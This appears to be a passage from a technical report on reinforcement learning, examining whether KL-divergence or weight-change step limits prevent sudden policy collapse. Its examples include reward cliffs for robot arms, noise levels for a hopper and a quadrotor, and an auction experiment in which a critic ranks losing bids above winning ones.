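Suppose the elbow earns a reward of 1 for any torque below 5 newton-metres but hits its end stop and earns nothing above that. Without noise, raising the torque from 4.99 to 5.01 loses the whole reward. With a σ of 1, the same change in the mean lowers the expected reward only from 0.504 to 0.496, because the arm was already hitting the stop about half the time. Noise smooths the expected return by spreading the collisions over more policies, including those with a mean torque below 5.

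This is a good reason to measure steps by KL divergence. At a step limit of 0.01, the mean can move by at most 0.14σ. If σ stays the same, one update can lower the expected reward for this single decision by at most 0.056, wherever the cliff is, whereas a cap on weight changes doesn't guarantee any such limit.

Over a whole trial, this assurance mostly disappears because the divergences at each step add up, as they did for the cup-carrying arm. The noisy policy's return still changes continuously as the policy changes, but a single update can lower it nearly as far as it can fall.

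The amount of noise also matters. When the team trained a hopper to stand, noise with a σ of 0.05 or 0.5 worked, but 0.005 left the return too jagged and 5 blurred it too much. They also started training a simulated quadrotor from its optimal policy. Its two propellers must push equally hard or it flips, so the optimal policy sits on a narrow spike in the return. Averaging over noise removed the spike, and the return collapsed after one round of training and never recovered. A step limit would have slowed this, but training would still have moved the policy away from the best noise-free controller.

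Switching the noise off after training brings the sharp edges back. Rahn and colleagues tested all their policies with the noise off, so a KL limit on the noisy policies would not have ruled out the failures they saw. They also didn't measure KL divergences, and their updates may not have been small by that measure. TD3 changes each weight by about 0.0003 per gradient step. If all 256 weights leading to one action moved in the same direction, with typical inputs of 0.5, the action would shift by about 0.04. With TD3's exploration noise of 0.1, that shift gives a KL divergence of 0.07, seven times TRPO's usual limit, though most updates should be much smaller.

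The PPO policies are closer to the methods in this report because clipping restrains their updates, but the listed learning rate of 0.0026 is almost nine times the common 0.0003, and clipping works less well at high rates. The failure rate of up to 10% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a strict step limit. The way the robots failed is more likely to recur under such a limit. A walker can fall because of one slightly wrong action at a critical moment, and a limit on the average change across states hardly constrains a change that affects so few of them.

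### A critic that ranks actions the wrong way round

In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied a sudden drop in reward in a simulated auction. The learner bids in five auctions per trial against a rival who always bids 5. Bids below 5 lose and earn nothing, while the most profitable bids are just above 5. If an update moves nearly all the bids below 5, the learner gets almost no reward to learn from, much like the robot in the five-state chain that REPS was tested on.

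The team first used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed. At the lowest of three fixed learning rates, reward rose briefly in all three runs and then fell to almost zero. The team then capped the total change in the weights at each update, and every REINFORCE run kept a high reward for 1,000 updates at all three cap sizes tested.

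The cap was less reliable for a method that learns from a critic. In one set of runs, which also used a smoother output function, none of the three runs with the tightest cap collapsed, two of three collapsed with a looser cap, and all three collapsed with the loosest. The tight cap may have prevented the collapse or only delayed it until after the experiment ended.

Kumar and colleagues examined the critic shortly before one collapse in a run without a cap. In the state they checked, a losing bid just below 5 was worth about 10, because later auctions could still yield reward, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic estimated these values at about 0 and −5. It therefore ranked losing above winning, an error that smaller steps can't correct, and the updates moved the policy in the wrong direction.

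The cap applied to the weights, and the team left tests of TRPO and PPO to future work. A KL limit would probably have the same weakness. The policy started with a mean bid of 10 and a σ of 0.5, so a limit of 0.01 would let the mean fall by 0.07 per update. If σ stayed the same and the critic kept assigning higher values to lower bids, the mean would reach the edge after 71 updates. Training could correct the critic in that time, as long as some bids were still winning.
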